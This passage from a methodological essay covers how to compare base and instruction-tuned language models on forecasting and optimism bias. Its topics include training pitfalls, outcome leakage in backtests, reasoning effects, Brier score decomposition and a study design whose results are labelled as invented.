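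A test on clinical cases shows how the method can fail. The model reads a patient's history, examination, laboratory results and imaging reports, and names one of four conditions. Wang and Heckel used four labeled cases, one for each condition. Gemma-3-1B's accuracy rose from 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, to 42.3%. The accuracy of MedGemma-3-4B, an instruction-tuned medical model, rose from 69.4% to 86%, which is further evidence that tuned models can be unfamiliar with a task. Two Qwen3 models were then about as accurate as the human doctors in an earlier study.

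When the researchers skipped the labeled cases and trained a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on majority answers alone, it diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. Each of those responses agreed with the majority and earned a reward. The model's accuracy was 25.0%, the same as always naming one of four equally weighted conditions.

### When the right answer is uncertain

The best possible forecast may be a probability such as 60%, whereas a mathematics problem has one correct answer and a patient's records usually point to one diagnosis. If 60% of new shops with similar descriptions survive their first year, a well-calibrated model writes "open" in 60% of its responses and "closed" in the rest. It is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Rewarding the majority answer pushes the model toward writing "open" every time, which raises its accuracy to 60%.

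But a researcher who uses the share of "open" responses as the forecast now gets 100% instead of 60%. The model looks 40 points too optimistic, and the average squared error rises from 0.24 to 0.40 even though the model's accuracy has improved.

This sharpening can also distort the comparison between a base model and its tuned version. If the base model gives a shop a 45% chance of survival and the tuned model gives it 55%, training on majority answers pushes these estimates toward 0% and 100%, and the 10-point gap grows toward 100 points. If they start at 60% and 90%, both move toward 100% and the 30-point gap shrinks toward zero.

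The stage with one labeled example has a related problem, because a model rewarded a hundred times for answering "closed" may start to predict closure everywhere. Memorizing an answer is of little use in mathematics, where the answer to one problem is usually wrong for the next, but "closed" is a possible answer for every shop. Using one surviving shop and one closed shop would prevent this error but might pull forecasts toward 50%.

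Asking for percentages might make the majority vote usable, because the model's answers could then agree on "60%" and earn a reward without the model becoming more certain of the outcome. A model that usually answers 80% would learn to give that answer more consistently. An optimistic bias would therefore survive the training, as a study of bias requires. Wang and Heckel did not test this.

### How training removes the bias under study

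Ordinary supervised training on past outcomes avoids the sharpening but creates another difficulty. Suppose a researcher trains both models on shops whose fate is known. Let zᵢ be a model's initial log odds that shop i survives, let yᵢ be 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't, and suppose that training does nothing except add a constant b to every forecast's log odds:

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(zᵢ + b))).

The training loss is the sum of −log p(actual outcome). Its derivative with respect to b, a constant added to the log-odds of every forecast, is Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ), which is zero only when the average forecast equals the share of shops that survived. After enough training, any model that can make this shift therefore has a signed bias of zero on the training cases. If the test shops come from the same population, the bias there will also be close to zero, however optimistic or pessimistic the model's forecasts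 were before training.

Training both models on the task helps when a study asks which one better distinguishes shops that survive from those that close, because a difference in general optimism no longer affects the comparison. The same training makes it impossible to test whether instruction tuning makes a model optimistic, because it removes the bias the study is meant to measure. Finding no bias in either model afterwards would not show what they predicted before.

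It also takes little data to estimate how often shops survive. If the true rate is 40%, the 95% margin of error is about 30 percentage points for a random sample of 10 shops, 10 points for 100 shops, and 3 points for 1,000. The 100,000 practice questions that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used for MMLU would be far more than enough.

### Practice on a different subject

One remedy is to train both models on questions of the same form about another subject. The ARC and HellaSwag results suggest that this can work, since practice questions from other tests removed the newer models' lead. The MMLU-Pro result suggests that the form has to match closely. For a test of yes-or-no questions about shops, the training data could be the questions about delayed trains suggested earlier as worked examples.

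The training should also reward a model for stating its uncertainty accurately. A *proper scoring rule* gives a forecaster the best expected score when it reports the probability it believes. Next-token training already uses such a rule, so training on real train journeys rewards intermediate probabilities when the outcome is uncertain. Practice questions with certain answers, such as reading exercises, would teach the same format but reward probabilities near 0% and 100%.

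It also helps to test both models before training and at several points during it. In these invented results, 40% of the test shops survived. The ranking score is how often the model gave the surviving shop the higher forecast when a survivor was paired with a shop that closed. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Training | Base bias | Tuned bias | Base ranking | Tuned ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
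| None | −12 | +20 | 55% | 66% |
| 200 trains | −4 | +18 | 66% | 67% |
| 2,000 trains | −3 | +17 | 67% | 67% |
| 2,000 shops | 0 | 0 | 74% | 74% |

Without training, the tuned model seems to know much more about shops than the base model. After training on 200 trains, the base model ranks the shops almost as well. The train data contained no information about shops, so the training must have drawn out knowledge the base model already had. Training on ten times as many trains adds almost nothing. The tuned model's optimism barely changes, so unfamiliarity with the task is unlikely to be its cause. Training on shops removes the optimism and raises both models' ranking scores by another 7 points, because the models learn from the outcomes which kinds of shop close. A researcher who reported only the last row would find no difference between the models.

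Practice on trains can still teach a model about outcomes in general. If the tuned model predicts that 70% of the trains will arrive on time and only half do, it may learn to lower all its forecasts, including those for shops. The researcher can check by training one copy of each model on a set in which most trains arrived on time and another copy on a set in which most didn't. If the first copy gives higher forecasts for shops than the second, the practice is changing the bias as well as the format, and the difference between the copies shows by how much.

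The survey benchmark of Hu and colleagues would suit this design. It contains more than 10.9 million combinations of a question and a group of people, and its two main tests use only 13,510 of them, which leaves plenty for training. A researcher could train both models in a pair on some of the datasets and test them on the others. The split should be between whole datasets, because one age group's answers to a question reveal a lot about another group's answers. Both models could learn to state percentages, which would remove the need for two different readouts. If the tuned model still predicted too much agreement on divisive questions after this training, its concentrated forecasts would be harder to dismiss as a product of how it usually answers.

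## Other differences between the two checkpoints

A study can give a base model and its instruction-tuned version the same prompt, readout and practice and still not isolate the effect of instruction tuning, because the two checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at different points in training) can differ in other ways. The tuned model may have trained on more recent text, the base model may also have trained on instructions, and often only the tuned model can reason usefully before it answers.

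### Outcomes the tuned model has already read

Developers tune a model after pretraining it, sometimes months later. The demonstrations and rater comparisons they collect in the meantime can mention events that happened after the base model's training data ends. If a study tests predictions of those events, the tuned model may have learned the outcome during tuning, while the base model has to predict it.

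A small amount of leakage can change a comparison. Suppose that without leakage both models would have an average squared error of 0.20 and a signed bias of +20 points, but the tuned model's training data includes the outcomes of a representative 10% of the questions, and it gets those exactly right. Its error falls to 0.18 and its bias to +18 points, so it looks more accurate and less optimistic than the base model. The effect can be larger when questions are related, since training data that includes the winner of an election can also help a model answer questions about the new government.

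Researchers run this risk because they usually backtest forecasters, which means testing them on past events instead of waiting months for new ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes several ways for outcomes to leak into a backtest. In one of them, a model deduces the answer from the fact that the outcome is already known. For example, someone could have asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can deduce that she didn't, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and the researcher already has an answer. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another had this flaw. Both models in a pair get the same questions, but a tuned model that reasons before it answers is more likely to make the deduction.

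Search tools can also leak outcomes. When Paleka and colleagues limited a search to January–September 2024, it returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October. If only the tuned model can use a search tool, only the tuned model gains from such leaks. Giving both models the same articles exposes them to the same leaked information but doesn't remove it.

A stated cutoff date is weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on later text. Developers publish the date to tell users when a model's answers become unreliable, not to guarantee that its training data stops there. The date may cover only the pretraining text and leave out later preference data. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for example, had a documented cutoff of October 2023 and denied knowledge of any meeting that year between Presidents Biden and Xi. When the system prompt gave the cutoff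 as November 2023, the model correctly answered that they had met on November 15. Paleka and colleagues can't confirm that the news was in its training data, because newspapers were already discussing a visit in October and the model could have guessed the date. But a model's denial is still poor evidence that an outcome was absent from its training data.

Studies of matched pairs have relied on such dates. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, tested base and tuned versions of two OLMo models on resolved Metaculus questions, assuming that both versions of each model had the same cutoff. On 188 yes-or-no questions, the tuned OLMo-7B was right 65% of the time and the base version 21%. Leakage might have helped the tuned model, but it can't explain why the base model scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. The base model could have scored that low by usually giving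 the same answer or by giving many unusable ones. On 145 questions, the tuned OLMo-2-7B scored 59% and the base version 51%, a difference small enough to be chance.

Sorting the questions by date can reveal leakage. In a hypothetical example, the tuned model leads by 11 points on events between the base model's cutoff and the tuned model's release, but by only 4 points on events after the release. Leakage would produce such a drop. But with 200 questions in each period, the standard error of the 7-point drop is also about 7 points, and the later questions may be harder. Even fewer questions are available for models with recent cutoffs, a problem that *WorldReasoner* (2026) acknowledges in its own forecasting results.

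### Questions about the real future

Asking about events that no one knows yet is a more reliable remedy. *ForecastBench* uses only questions that are still open when the forecasts come in. For a matched pair, the developer must have finished both models before the questions resolve. For researchers who can't wait for questions to resolve, Paleka and colleagues recommend using events from after the model's release, since developers rarely change the weights of a released version. The system prompt also needs checking, because it can mention events from after the training data ends. Anthropic's prompt for its Claude app reportedly mentioned the US presidential inauguration of January 2025, although the model's training data ended in November 2024.

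If the questions are still open, the tuned model can't have been trained on the outcomes, but its training data may still include more recent background information than the base model's. If that data runs six months later, for example, it may include reports of a sharp rise in shop rents, which could lead the tuned model to forecast more closures. Putting the recent facts in both prompts reduces this advantage.

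Another approach is to train models only on text from before a chosen date. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters each and yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Its developers tuned each model on instructions made from that model's pretraining documents, so the base and tuned versions have the same cutoff. Such pairs would suit a comparison of forecasts, but the models are weak. Each trained on about 100 billion tokens, while a large commercial developer may use tens of trillions. For similar reasons, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes the accuracy of its own date-limited models as a conservative lower bound.

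How much leakage matters depends on the task. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) predicted next-day stock returns from financial news. Trading on their date-limited model's predictions earned about as much, relative to risk, as trading on those of leading models without a date limit, so they judge the benefit of future data to be modest there. Leakage could be far greater for an election or a famous bankruptcy, which thousands of later articles mention.

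### Instructions in the base model's training text

Base models are trained only to predict the next token, but developers now include a lot of text that resembles instruction-tuning data in that training. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), earlier Qwen models generated trillions of tokens for pretraining, including questions with answers, instructions and textbooks. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes how a data supplier generated more than 8 trillion tokens for Arcee's Trinity Large, some of them by turning web pages into question–answer pairs.

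Developers add more of this material in *midtraining*, a shorter stage of next-token training on selected text that follows the main pretraining. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that instructions and question–answer data are increasingly common at this stage. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing ordinary text with a large collection of instructions and replies. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) reports using an instruction-tuned model to write questions and answers for midtraining.

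*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact amounts for an open model. Its midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens contained 13.9 billion tokens of questions and answers, 8.3 billion of written reasoning and 6.1 billion of instructions with replies. Some of the instructions came from the fine-tuning data for Tülu 3, an earlier instruction-tuned model. Together these sources make up only about 0.5% of the base model's training text, but they were used near the end of training.

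Ettinger and colleagues trained one model on a midtraining mix that included instructions and written reasoning, and another on the same number of tokens without them. The first model scored higher in every category of base-model test. Its average was 50.7, compared with 48.8 for the second model, and its mathematics score was 48.7, compared with 43.1.

Olmo 3's developers removed the chat template from these conversations and separated the messages with blank lines. When they had left the template's special tokens in, the model wrote the tokens into its answers, and its score on GSM8K fell from 49% to 0%, mainly because the scoring software could no longer find the answers. So when a researcher tests this base model in both formats, the template is still new to it, although it was trained on conversations in which an assistant answers a user.

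Instruction data in pretraining can help a comparison by teaching the base model to give readable answers, but it can also hide the effect under study. If a developer included a tuned model's encouraging replies to people's plans in the pretraining text, the base model would learn to respond to such plans in the same way. A study might then find both models equally optimistic and wrongly conclude that instruction tuning has no effect on optimism.

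Older base models are less likely to have trained on other models' output. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's davinci-002 as a relatively clean example, because no one can rule out such training for Llama or Mistral base models. But an old model may be too weak to forecast well, so a poor result from it would be limited evidence about base models in general.

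### Testing the model after each stage

When developers release a checkpoint after every training stage, researchers can find where a change in forecasts begins. Ettinger and colleagues released such checkpoints for Olmo 3. The base model went through pretraining, midtraining and training on long documents. One branch, Olmo 3 Instruct, then went through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning. A researcher could give every checkpoint the same forecasting questions and get results like these invented ones, in percentage points.

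| Last stage completed | Signed bias | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | −6 | |
| Midtraining | +2 | +8 |
| Long documents | +2 | 0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +5 | +3 |
| Preference optimization | +16 | +11 |
| Reinforcement learning | +17 | +1 |

The usual comparison, between the finished base model (third row) and the final tuned model, shows a shift of 15 points toward optimism but misses the 8 points that appeared during midtraining. If, as in the table, supervised fine-tuning adds 3 points and preference optimization adds 11, the optimism probably comes more from the raters' preferences than from imitating assistant replies. Nakkiran and colleagues compared training stages in this way to trace a Mistral model's overconfidence to the preference stage.

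Each row still combines several changes. Midtraining added mathematics, code and web pages along with the instructions, so the 8 points could come from any of them. To find out which, a developer would have to repeat the stage without one ingredient, as Ettinger and colleagues did when they left out the instructions and written reasoning. The order of the stages also matters, because preference optimization might have a different effect on a model that had not been fine-tuned first. Olmo 3's RL-Zero version, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, allows a partial check on this.

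A model's ability to follow a format also changes between training stages. Bias could jump at supervised fine-tuning just because the model has started to put its probability on the allowed answers, so each checkpoint's bias should be reported with its decision-token mass, the total probability on those answers.

Open training data also helps researchers check for leakage. *OLMoTrace* (2025) is a tool that finds passages of a model's output in the model's training text. For the tuned version of OLMo 2 32B, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens, including the 1.6 billion used after midtraining. If a forecast names the outcome of a test event, a researcher can check whether a training document reported that outcome and which training stage included the document. Finding no match doesn't rule out leakage, because a document may have reported the outcome in other words.

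### Reasoning before the answer

Many tuned models can write out their reasoning before giving a forecast. Jia and Mu found that base models seldom do this reliably, even when given worked examples. A study that lets each model answer in its usual way may therefore compare a forecast made after several hundred words of reasoning with one made immediately.

The extra reasoning seems to matter little for predicting how groups of people answer questions. Hu and colleagues tested four tuned models, all now old, with less and more reasoning, and scored them out of 100.

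| Model | Change in reasoning | Less | More |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Low to high effort | 27.77 | 28.99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None to 4,000 tokens | 40.80 | 39.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | Direct to step-by-step | 34.55 | 33.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Direct to step-by-step | 32.89 | 33.16 |

No score changed by more than 1.5 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that deliberation makes a model too rational to predict people, who often answer by rules of thumb. If so, the result may not apply to events that depend on more than people's quick choices.

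Newer work on forecasting events gives mixed results on whether more reasoning helps. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) ran GPT-5.4 at low, medium and high reasoning effort on 90 Polymarket questions that resolved in May 2026. A plain agent that searched the web before forecasting did markedly worse at low effort, while the performance of an agent that followed a structured procedure stayed fairly stable. But effort can also change how much an agent searches, so the plain agent may have done worse partly because it had less evidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), GPT-5.2 at its highest effort was worse calibrated on prediction-market questions than simpler models. Those models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning was the cause.

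*System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied the reasoning within the same model, though forecasting made up only part of its 87 tasks. With up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 75.6%, but its average confidence rose from 81.4% to 97.4%, so its Brier score worsened from 0.391 to 0.430. Whether reasoning appears to help depends on whether a study measures accuracy or the quality of the probabilities.

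Some of this overconfidence may come from how the probabilities were measured. For models that always reason, Chen and colleagues read the probability of each option after the reasoning. If they did the same here, each forecast depends on a single chain of reasoning that has already reached an answer, as in the bicycle example.

Cutting the reasoning short can be worse than having none. In the same tests, a limit of 128 tokens lowered DiffusionGemma's accuracy from 69.7% to 56.3%. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), which asked models for numerical estimates, found no consistent relationship between reasoning effort and error. But at low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner gave invalid responses to 88.8% of questions because it used up its 2,000 tokens before answering. Its score for probabilities looked better at low effort than at high effort because the few questions it answered tended to be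 easier.

### Forbidding, matching or allowing it

Whether to allow reasoning depends on the study's purpose. A researcher who wants to learn how tuning changed the weights can turn reasoning off and read each model's probabilities from a single forward pass. But researchers can't turn reasoning off in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and three other models that Chen and colleagues tested. This method also misses any bias that appears only when the model writes at length, which matters for a consequence simulator.

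A researcher can locate such a bias by giving both models the same reasoning. The researcher collects drafts from both models, cuts each one off before its conclusion, and has both models finish every draft. These invented results show the average forecast probability that a shop will survive.

| | After the base model's drafts | After the tuned model's drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model answers | 44% | 63% |
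| Tuned model answers | 49% | 69% |

Using the tuned model's drafts instead of the base model's raises the forecast by about 20 points, whichever model finishes them. Using the tuned model to finish the drafts raises it by only 5 or 6 points. Most of the tuned model's optimism therefore comes from what it writes about the shop, perhaps because it lists more reasons for success than for failure. If the base model can't write usable drafts even with worked examples, the right-hand column still shows whether the two models make different forecasts from the same reasoning.

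For someone choosing a system to use, the fair comparison is between each model's best forecasts, with their costs reported. There is no reason to forbid reasoning or match conditions between the models, because reasoning is part of what the tuned model offers. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model that Chen and colleagues tested, and it cost about 70 times as much as a fast model.

### Models without a public base version

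Many of the strongest models can't be included in any of these comparisons because their developers have not released a base version. All the closed models that Hu and colleagues tested were tuned, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which predicted people best. Some open models also lack a released base version, as Ettinger and colleagues note for Qwen 3 32B.

The closed models left out of these comparisons are also the better forecasters. In the forecasting tasks of *System1-Arena*, Claude Opus 5.5 was right 61.6% of the time, versus 42.7% for the best open language model. Researchers can measure whether a closed model is optimistic, and whether its optimism changes with the prompt or the amount of reasoning, but they can't tell how much of it came from instruction tuning. Results from smaller open pairs may not carry over to these models, because larger size favored the base models in the repeated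 games but the tuned models on the survey benchmark.

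## A test of optimism in a consequence simulator, step by step

The following design tests whether instruction tuning makes a model too hopeful about the consequences of advice. Nobody has run it, and all of its results are invented for illustration.

### The closest study so far

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, compared 11 matched pairs on 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam. They asked in separate prompts for the probability of the good outcome and of the bad one, each from 0 to 100, and calculated

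skew = P(good) − (100 − P(bad)).

They read a positive skew as optimism. Tuning lowered the score by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen pairs and raised it by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama pairs.

But the formula simplifies to P(good) + P(bad) − 100, which stays the same if the two answers are swapped. A model that gives success 70 and failure 50 scores +20, and so does one that gives success 50 and failure 70. The score shows only whether the two answers add up to more than 100, as they will if a model overrates whichever outcome it is asked about. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1 and counts as optimistic, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −7.7 and counts as pessimistic. But averaging P(good) with 100 − P(bad) gives both models a success forecast of about 47%. The shifts in the matched pairs therefore don't show that tuning made any model more or less optimistic.

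The study's scenarios are fictional and have no recorded outcomes, so even if the shift is real, we can't tell which version was closer to the truth. Every model also received the same long instructions and had to reply in JSON, which suits tuned models. Software could parse only 11% of the replies from the base version of Mistral-Small-24B, compared with 100% from the tuned version.

### Cases with known endings

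The researcher needs cases in which someone acted on advice and someone else recorded the result. Suppose several charities follow up with every client who acted on a chatbot's advice about housing, work or debt, not only those who report back, and record after a month whether the problem was solved. The cases should begin after the release of every model in the study, so that the outcomes can't be in any model's training data.

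The researcher collects 260 cases and uses 60 to choose prompts and 200 for the test. Of the 200 test cases, 90 (45%) end well. The test cases include some kinds of problem that advice usually solves and some that it rarely solves, because overconfidence alone can look like optimism when most cases end well.

People who don't know how the cases ended should write the descriptions. A writer who knew that a case ended badly might mention the landlord's temper and give away the outcome. Cho and Koshiyama measured how much one added sentence changes a forecast. GPT-5.4's average estimate was 20.5 points higher with a favorable sentence than with an unfavorable one, and Claude Sonnet's was 25.8 points higher.

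Adding a set of cases in which clients ignored the advice would show whether a model's predictions are too optimistic in general or only when clients follow advice. This difference matters for RLHS because a simulator that overrates only the results of acting favors advice to act.

### Scoring bias and accuracy

Let pᵢ be the forecast probability that case i ends well, and let yᵢ be 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. For n cases, the signed bias is

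bias = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ).

The Brier score, in the version that Lu used, is

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

The Brier score combines three quantities, and separating them takes a little algebra, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out. Put all the cases that received the same forecast pₖ into a group. If a share qₖ of them ended well, their average squared error is

qₖ(pₖ − 1)² + (1 − qₖ)pₖ² = (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ).

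With wₖ as the group's share of all cases and ȳ as the overall share that ended well, averaging over the groups gives

Brier = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ).

The first sum is the calibration error, which is zero if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. The second sum is discrimination, which grows as the forecasts better separate cases that end well from cases that end badly. The last term, outcome uncertainty, depends only on the cases, so it is the same for every model. Here it is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475.

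A forecaster that gives 45% for every case has no signed bias and no calibration error, but it also has no discrimination, because all the cases are in one group. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out that the outcome uncertainty is the Brier score of this forecaster, so a model beats the forecaster only if its discrimination exceeds its calibration error. A base model whose average forecast looks realistic may therefore fail to distinguish cases with different outcomes.

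The table compares this constant forecast with two invented models. The base model gives half of the cases a 32% chance of ending well, and 30% of those do. It gives the other half a 62% chance, and 60% of those do. The tuned model gives half of the cases a 46% chance, and 25% of those end well. It gives the other half an 86% chance, and 65% of those do.

| Forecaster | Signed bias | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
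|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 45% | 0.00 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.2475 |
| Base | +0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.0225 | 0.2254 |
| Tuned | +0.21 | 0.0441 | 0.0400 | 0.2516 |

The tuned model is the best at telling the cases apart but has the worst Brier score, slightly worse than the constant forecast. Its forecasts are 21 points too high in both groups, which is consistent with optimism rather than overconfidence, since overconfidence would have made the low forecasts too low.

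The discrimination term ignores direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong gets the highest possible value. The researcher should therefore also report the ranking score, which would reveal a reversal like the one in the tuned Llama-3-70B's bargaining forecasts.

Real forecasts take many values, so the researcher has to sort them into bins. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) reports that the exact form of the three terms is still in dispute. Bins with few cases inflate the discrimination term by chance. With ten bins of 20 cases each, forecasts unrelated to the outcomes would get a discrimination of about 9 × 0.2475 / 200 = 0.011, half of the base model's value in the table. Signed bias and the ranking score can be computed without bins.

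### Models, prompts and readouts

The study uses eight matched pairs, two from each of four model families, since tuning may not affect every family alike.

Every model, base and tuned, gets every case in four kinds of prompt:

- a plain-text question after four solved examples, two with good endings and two with bad, with several sets of examples in varied order;
- the opening of a charity's case log;
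- the opening of a news report;
- the tuned model's chat template, with a question and no examples.

The test includes a news report because its slant is easy to predict. If a model's forecasts don't fall when the prompt changes from a case log to a news report, the model may not be treating the prompt as a document at all.

Each prompt also has two readouts. The first uses token probabilities. The prompt ends either with "Problem solved (yes/no):" or with "Problem continuing (yes/no):", and the forecast is

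p = [P(yes | solved?) + 1 − P(yes | continuing?)] / 2.

This keeps the useful part of Cho and Koshiyama's method, which is to ask about both outcomes. If a model favors the word "yes", the preference raises both probabilities and cancels out.

For the written readout, the model describes the following month, as a consequence simulator would. Software draws 20 continuations for each case, and a helper model that isn't told which model wrote them records how each one ends. The forecast is the share that end well. Twenty continuations give a noisy forecast for a single case, but over 200 cases the sampling error of the average forecast is less than one percentage point. Sampling noise affects the Brier score more, raising it by as much as 0.0125.

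Lowering the temperature reduces that noise, because the model then nearly always writes its most likely ending, but it can also change the average. Miller (2024) advises against it for this reason in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of model testing. His example also applies to forecasts. Suppose a model's probability of a good ending is spread evenly from one third to one across the cases, with an average of 67%. At a temperature of zero, every case above 50% ends well every time and every case below 50% ends badly, so 75% of the stories end well, an increase of 8 points caused only by the temperature.

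### Equal effort on the prompts

Researchers usually revise a prompt after seeing its output. If they revise the tuned model's prompt ten times and the base model's once, the comparison partly measures the difference in effort. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulated this imbalance for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. Giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their default prompts changed the ranking meaningfully.

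Giving every model the same prompt can also bias the comparison. *Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) used software to improve the instructions separately for each of five tuned models on eight datasets. Rankings before and after had an average Kendall's τ of 0.23, so roughly four in ten pairs of models changed order. On GSM8K, a model with 8 billion parameters moved to the top. With five models and one optimization run for each, some of this movement could be noise.

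In the illustrative study, the researcher writes 20 versions of each kind of prompt and tries all of them on both models, using the 60 cases set aside. The researcher then picks the two best versions for each model and runs both models on all four in the main test. If each model were tested only on its own best versions, the comparison would again change the weights and the prompt together.

The researcher should choose the best version by its ranking score, which doesn't change if every forecast rises by the same amount, and by its share of readable answers. Choosing by the lowest Brier score or the smallest signed bias could remove the optimism that the study is meant to detect. For example, a version that began "Most problems like this one continue" might score best only because it lowered an optimistic model's forecasts. For the same reason, no version may state how often such problems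 get solved.

The person or program that writes the versions can also give one model an advantage. Sadjoli and colleagues used GPT-4o to suggest improvements, and a tuned model may be better at writing instructions than at writing the opening of a convincing case log. This advantage would be smaller if people who know each kind of document wrote the versions. Equal effort may still help one model more than the other, and with only 60 cases a ranking score has a standard error of about 7 points, so some of the choices will be due to chance.

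### Rules for unreadable answers

The researcher decides how to treat unreadable answers before seeing any forecasts from the main test. For token probabilities, the researcher might keep a case only if both models put at least 80% of their probability on "yes" and "no". For written answers, the helper can record "neither" when a continuation doesn't reach an ending, and the researcher can keep a case if each model has at least 15 usable continuations out of 20.

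*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) uses a similar procedure to compare models' answers to questionnaires in Chinese and English. It calculates a difference only when both answers are valid, and analyzes missing answers separately. In the test of optimism, suppose that only the base model fails to give a valid answer on 24 cases, and only the tuned model fails on 4. That imbalance is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the researcher should check whether the 24 cases share a feature, such as long histories.

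The study should also report the worst-case and best-case averages. If only 11% of a model's answers are readable, the two averages are 89 points apart, and the result shouldn't be used as evidence for or against tuning.

### The invented results

These are the mean forecasts of a good ending. The true share was 0.45.

| Prompt | Base, probabilities | Tuned, probabilities | Base, written | Tuned, written |
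|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question with examples | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Case log | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| News report | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Chat template | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Suppose a researcher ran only the usual comparison, in which the base model continues a case log and the tuned model writes an answer in its chat template. The mean forecast would be 0.47 for the base model and 0.66 for the tuned model, with signed biases of +0.02 and +0.21. The obvious conclusion from this native gap of 0.19 would be that tuning made a nearly unbiased model very optimistic.

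With the same case log and readout, the tuned model has a mean forecast of 0.52 and a signed bias of +0.07. The matched gap is therefore 0.05, about a quarter of the native gap. Moving the tuned model from the case log to the chat template adds 0.09, and having it write the answer adds the remaining 0.05. These shares would differ if the changes were made in another order.

The native gap also depends on which prompt counts as native for the base model. A question with examples is plain text too, and with that prompt the base model's mean forecast is 0.58, a signed bias of +0.13. The native gap would then be 0.08 instead of 0.19. Switching between these two reasonable plain-text prompts moves the base model's mean forecast by 0.11, more than twice the effect of changing the weights.

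### How certain is the gap?

Both models forecast the same cases, so the researcher can subtract one forecast from the other case by case. The outcome cancels:

(p_tuned − y) − (p_base − y) = p_tuned − p_base.

The gap in signed bias therefore doesn't depend on how the cases ended, and outcomes are needed only to decide which model is wrong. If 66% of the cases had ended well, the gap would still be 0.19, but the tuned model would have been right on average and the base model too pessimistic by that amount.

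Subtracting case by case also makes the gap more precise. Miller gives the formula for the standard error,

SE(gap) = √(SE_tuned² + SE_base² − 2r · SE_tuned · SE_base),

where r is the correlation between the two models' values across the cases. If each model's forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.20 and r is 0.6, the standard error over 200 cases is 0.013, compared with 0.020 if the researcher ignored the pairing. The 95% interval for the matched gap is then about 0.025 to 0.075. Each model's own bias is much less certain, because individual outcomes are partly luck. Its margin of error is between 6 and 7 points, so the base model's +0.02 is compatible with mild pessimism as well as mild optimism.

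The interval for the gap assumes that the cases are independent. If 40 of the tenants live in one building with one broken boiler, a model that expects the owner to repair it will be right or wrong about all 40. Miller found that accounting for related questions roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test. The researcher should resample whole buildings rather than individual tenants.

Prompts and model families are samples as well. To account for this, the researcher draws cases, prompt versions and families at random with replacement, recalculates the gap and repeats this several thousand times. The spread of the results shows how much the gap might change with other cases, prompts and families. Alternatively, the researcher can fit a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much results vary between cases and between prompts. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language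 model research in psychology* (2025) gives code for one that treats prompts as a source of random variation.

Resampling works poorly with four families because there are only 35 different ways to draw them, so it is better to show each family's result. Suppose the matched gaps for the four families are +0.12, +0.09, +0.02 and −0.03. Their average is 0.05, but the standard formula for four observations gives a 95% interval of −0.06 to +0.16 for the average across tuned models in general. The researcher can say that these models' predictions became more optimistic on average, but not that instruction tuning usually has this effect.

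To estimate the interaction between weights and prompt, the researcher subtracts the gap with the case log from the gap with the chat template for each case. With written answers, the average difference is 0.10 − 0.07 = 0.03, so the template seems to add a little to the effect of tuning.

### What each pattern would mean

If the gap keeps the same sign in every row and under both readouts, as it does in the invented table, the prompt format can't explain all of it. The tuned weights produce more hopeful forecasts, by 4 to 10 points in this example. With the news report, the more hopeful forecast is also more accurate, because both models are too pessimistic and the tuned model is closer to the true 0.45. Finding which stage of tuning causes the gap would require testing the checkpoint after each stage.

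Suppose instead that the gap is 0.19 in the native comparison but close to zero whenever both models get the same plain-text document. Tuning may still have had an effect, so the researcher should check the base model's forecasts inside the chat template. If they rise there too, the question or the template makes any model's forecasts more optimistic. If only the tuned model's forecasts rise, tuning did cause the optimism, but it appears only in the chat template.

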